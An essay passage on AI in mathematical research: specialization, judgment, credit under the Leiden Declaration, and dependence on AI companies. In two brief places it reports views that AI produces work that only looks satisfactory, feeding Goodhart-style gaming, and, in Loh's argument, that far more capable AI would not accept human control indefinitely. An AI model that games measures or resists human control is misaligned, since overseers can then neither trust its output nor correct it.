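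For example, a person who works through the proof of the theorem about sums of consecutive whole numbers may notice that every odd divisor of n other than 1 gives a different way to write n as such a sum. Fifteen has three such divisors, 3, 5 and 15, and three sums: 4 + 5 + 6, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, and 7 + 8. This is a better theorem than the original, which only settles whether a sum exists. If one person chooses the problems and another carries out the proofs, the first may never hear about the better theorem.

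In the August essay, Tao listed seven goals of mathematics, including solving problems, developing theories, training students and sustaining a community. Progress on one has usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of everything else. Tao expected this measure to fail if people pursued solutions too single-mindedly. He cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target. He thought AI was especially likely to cause this, because it is good at producing work that looks satisfactory and because AI companies profit from impressive, countable achievements.

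Tao's remedy was to state goals more precisely. A team could ask whoever carries out a proof to also report failed attempts and unexpected patterns. This works for benefits people already know about, but Tao thought they would discover some others only after losing them.

Guillen is more hopeful, arguing that much of the understanding comes after the proof, as mathematicians absorb a solution and find new uses for it. They can do this with a proof that came from AI. Collas agrees that people can still come to understand a subject after a machine has produced the proof, since each person has to work through their own confusion. But he worries that universities and funders will stop paying for the work of understanding because it produces nothing they can count.

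The mathematician Eduardo Sontag welcomes the change more than Tao does. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI: From Theorem Proving to Theorem Mining*, Sontag imagines AI producing vast numbers of theorems, proofs, counterexamples and conjectures. Mathematicians would act like orchestra conductors, choosing a direction, coordinating work across areas and judging which results matter. Sontag accepts that the output might be repetitive and uneven, but thinks it could cover mathematics more completely than people do now, so missing the experience of working through any one problem would matter less.

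How much the loss matters also depends on why people want the result. Bessis thinks it would be reasonable to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for plasma if that led to fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis, because he thinks the point of solving it is to gain understanding.

### Can people judge work they have never done?

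Mathematicians usually learn to judge strategies by carrying them out and seeing why some promising ones fail. Tao said in March that AI could take over tedious work that mathematicians used to give their graduate students. This would free the students' time, but they may have learned from some of that work. Commelin and colleagues recall that at a 2025 workshop in Leiden, some participants were eager to hand over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others felt that these parts might be essential to the craft. Andrew Granville, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, told Quanta Magazine (2025) he worried that outsourcing the more rigorous parts of mathematics to AI could harm researchers.

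Collas makes the most detailed case that judgment depends on practice. He was responding to a young mathematician's fear that people would end up only rating AI's results as interesting or beautiful. Collas thinks people who did only that would stop renewing the knowledge that made their ratings useful, because mathematicians use their understanding to decide where to look and gain more of it by looking.

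Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, as saying that he cares most about definitions, but that nobody can find the right ones "by pure thought". Mathematicians have to find problems they can't make progress on without a new concept. Even someone who specialized in building theories would therefore need close contact with problem-solving.

There is little data on what mathematicians would gain or lose by specializing in one task. Tao told the March audience that his students' homework scores were rising and their in-person test scores were falling, though not dramatically. He had the impression that the weakest students used AI to reach an average level, while the strongest tended to avoid it because they noticed their skills fading. He said he had no hard data. His observations are also about students doing coursework, who may differ from trained researchers who give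 up one task.

Teaching could adapt by giving more attention to posing problems, communicating ideas and criticizing arguments, as Commelin and colleagues recommend. They think mathematical skill may come to depend less on performing well-defined tasks than on knowing which ones to perform and why. One speaker in March, probably Tao, pointed out that chess players train with programs that score every position, so they learn at once when they have made a bad move. An AI tutor might give the same immediate feedback to someone attempting a proof.

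A score would help, but it wouldn't show why one strategy is better than another. A student who learned only that factoring scored better than drawing staircases of dots would not know what to try on the next problem. The tutor would also have to judge strategies well, and the evidence that AI can is still weak.

One compromise is for mathematicians to practice all six tasks before specializing, as doctors study general medicine before choosing a specialty. Matt Baker's experience suggests this approach. Baker learned to do research before AI tools existed and has since used them to prove and formalize new theorems. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career." Tao's call in August for tight restrictions on AI in the training of young mathematicians fits this approach too. If Collas is right,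 though, specialists would also have to keep doing some of the other tasks throughout their careers.

### Who gets the credit, and who answers for mistakes?

Specialists who understand only their own part cannot honestly take responsibility for a whole paper, as mathematicians expect every author to do.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany and colleagues, calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people when mathematicians use AI. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. Under the declaration, a paper's human authors are responsible if it contains an error or leaves out an important citation, even if AI did the work. They should also describe their use of AI, proof assistants and other mathematical software in a separate section of the paper. Tao supports this,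 and he particularly wants to avoid authors hiding their use of AI for fear of criticism.

These recommendations do not settle how the human authors should divide responsibility. A team could list every program it used without saying who checked the formal statement. Recording who did which task would help, and employers could also use the record to see what each person is good at. But someone would still have to answer for how the parts fit together, because a person can prove a lemma perfectly when the team needed a slightly different one.

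People may also lose credit to AI when later papers build on their work only indirectly. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that authors normally cite the results they use directly, but not all the earlier results behind those. As AI-generated proofs multiply, more human work will lie several steps behind new results, where nobody cites it. Bachman does not see how the declaration's recommendations would prevent this.

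Even when everyone knows who did what, mathematicians do not value the six tasks equally. Bessis writes that they have long given credit only for theorems. G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, dismissed explaining other people's work as a job "for second-rate minds". Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write up the proof. He later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive to write it up. Jaffe and Quinn had described the same problem in 1993.

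AI has already caused a dispute of this kind. Early in 2026, the startup Math Inc formalized Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on how densely equal spheres can fill space in 8 and 24 dimensions. According to Bessis, the Mathlib community had been working on the same formalization for years. The company built on the community's work, went silent, and then announced 200,000 lines of Lean that were not organized for others to reuse. The community could still tidy up the code, but it had lost the prestige of finishing first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalization, advised young people to choose "less shiny projects" that AI companies were less likely to ruin.

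Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being the first to solve a problem and more for explaining, refereeing and organizing results. Without such a change, building a career on those tasks would be risky. Bessis notes, in a reply to a reader, that hardly any large prizes or prestigious career tracks exist for anything except proving theorems.

### Would specialists become staff?

Mathematics has always been cheap to do, which has given mathematicians unusual freedom to choose their own questions. Specialists would depend more on whoever assigns the tasks and owns the tools. Collas thinks people should not settle for jobs labeling results as interesting, or checking and cleaning up the machine's output.

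The AI tools that mathematicians use belong mostly to AI companies. OpenAI has offered 100,000 researchers free access to its models. Collas regards this as dependency rather than partnership, because the company can withdraw access at any time. Alper and colleagues fear that mathematicians will start choosing questions because AI can handle them, rather than because experts think they matter. They also warn that universities short of money may accept unequal terms from companies. They recommend publicly supported laboratories independent of industry, and legal help for mathematicians who work with companies. Commelin and colleagues want academics to build open-source tools that the mathematical community controls.

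Guillen separates the technology from the companies that sell it. Guillen follows the social scientists Henry Farrell and Alison Gopnik and their co-authors in seeing LLMs as a way to use information that other people have gathered, somewhat like a library. On this view, a new idea from AI comes from mathematicians' shared work and should make them proud. Guillen hopes that communities will develop their own uses for LLMs, starting with models that anyone can download, but deliberately sets aside funding and training, which will largely determine whether specialists have secure jobs.

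Po-Shen Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, argues that if a profession adopts the principle that humans should help humanity flourish, advances in AI will create more work for its human experts than there are people to do it. Loh expects this shortage to eventually force AI to advance more slowly. Loh argues that the principle requires people to stay in charge. No known species has let a much less capable one control its future, so Loh does not expect far more capable AI to accept human control indefinitely. Loh's prediction depends on someone being willing to pay for the work. Even if it is right, experts who are in demand can have dull jobs with little influence.

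Mathematicians' concerns may also come partly from self-interest. Thousands of them signed declarations and open letters in 2026, and Loh quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who saw in the protests "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Established mathematicians benefit from the current system, and amateurs have much to gain from changing it. But self-interest does not explain the worries of students and junior researchers, who never had much control. Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, who was unsure how long mathematical research would last as a profession outside the most elite institutions.

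### Can a team of specialists give an expert-level talk?

In March, Tao looked forward to projects in which each participant does just one task. In August he proposed a rule of thumb that seems to conflict with this: authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to others. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it.

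One author who understands the whole argument would seem to be enough, because Tao wrote about the authors as a group and objected to proofs that *no* human can explain. STOC similarly asks for a video from only one author of each paper. If every author had to be able to give this talk alone, the rule would exclude much of the specialization Tao described in March. For example, a volunteer who had proved one lemma in Lean could not be an author.

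A team without such a person could still try to share the talk, with each member presenting their own part, but they would have difficulty answering questions. Suppose a team presents the theorem that a power of two is never a sum of consecutive positive whole numbers, and someone asks where the proof needs the numbers to be positive. The person who posed the problem knows that the theorem fails without this condition, because the integers from −7 to 8 add up to 8. The person who did the algebra knows that both factors in the formula have to be greater than 1. For the sum from −7 to 8, the factors are 16 and 1, so the algebra no longer produces an odd divisor greater than 1. Neither specialist can explain this without knowing something about the other's work.

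A team of specialists can therefore meet the rule if their knowledge overlaps enough to answer such questions, or if one of them works to understand the whole project. The maintainers of the Equational Theories Project had to do something similar. Nobody would need to know every line, because a good talk on that project would explain the main methods and the hardest cases rather than half a million separate proofs.

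Following Klowden and Tao's advice to stay broadly familiar with every stage of research would provide the overlap. Broad familiarity is not enough for an expert-level talk, but it would help the algebra specialist recognize that a question about negative numbers concerns their step. Mathematicians would then specialize in one task while still understanding the others broadly, which is compatible with both of Tao's statements.

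The rule still has drawbacks. Teams might leave narrow specialists off the list of authors, which would deny credit to people who had followed Tao's advice from March. The rule would also keep some correct results out of journals. Bessis expects formalized mathematics to split into a library that people understand and a collection of results known to be true that nobody has ever understood. He thinks the second could still be valuable. A team could put such a proof in a registry of formalized proofs, such as Palomar, which Tao lists as new infrastructure for mathematics.
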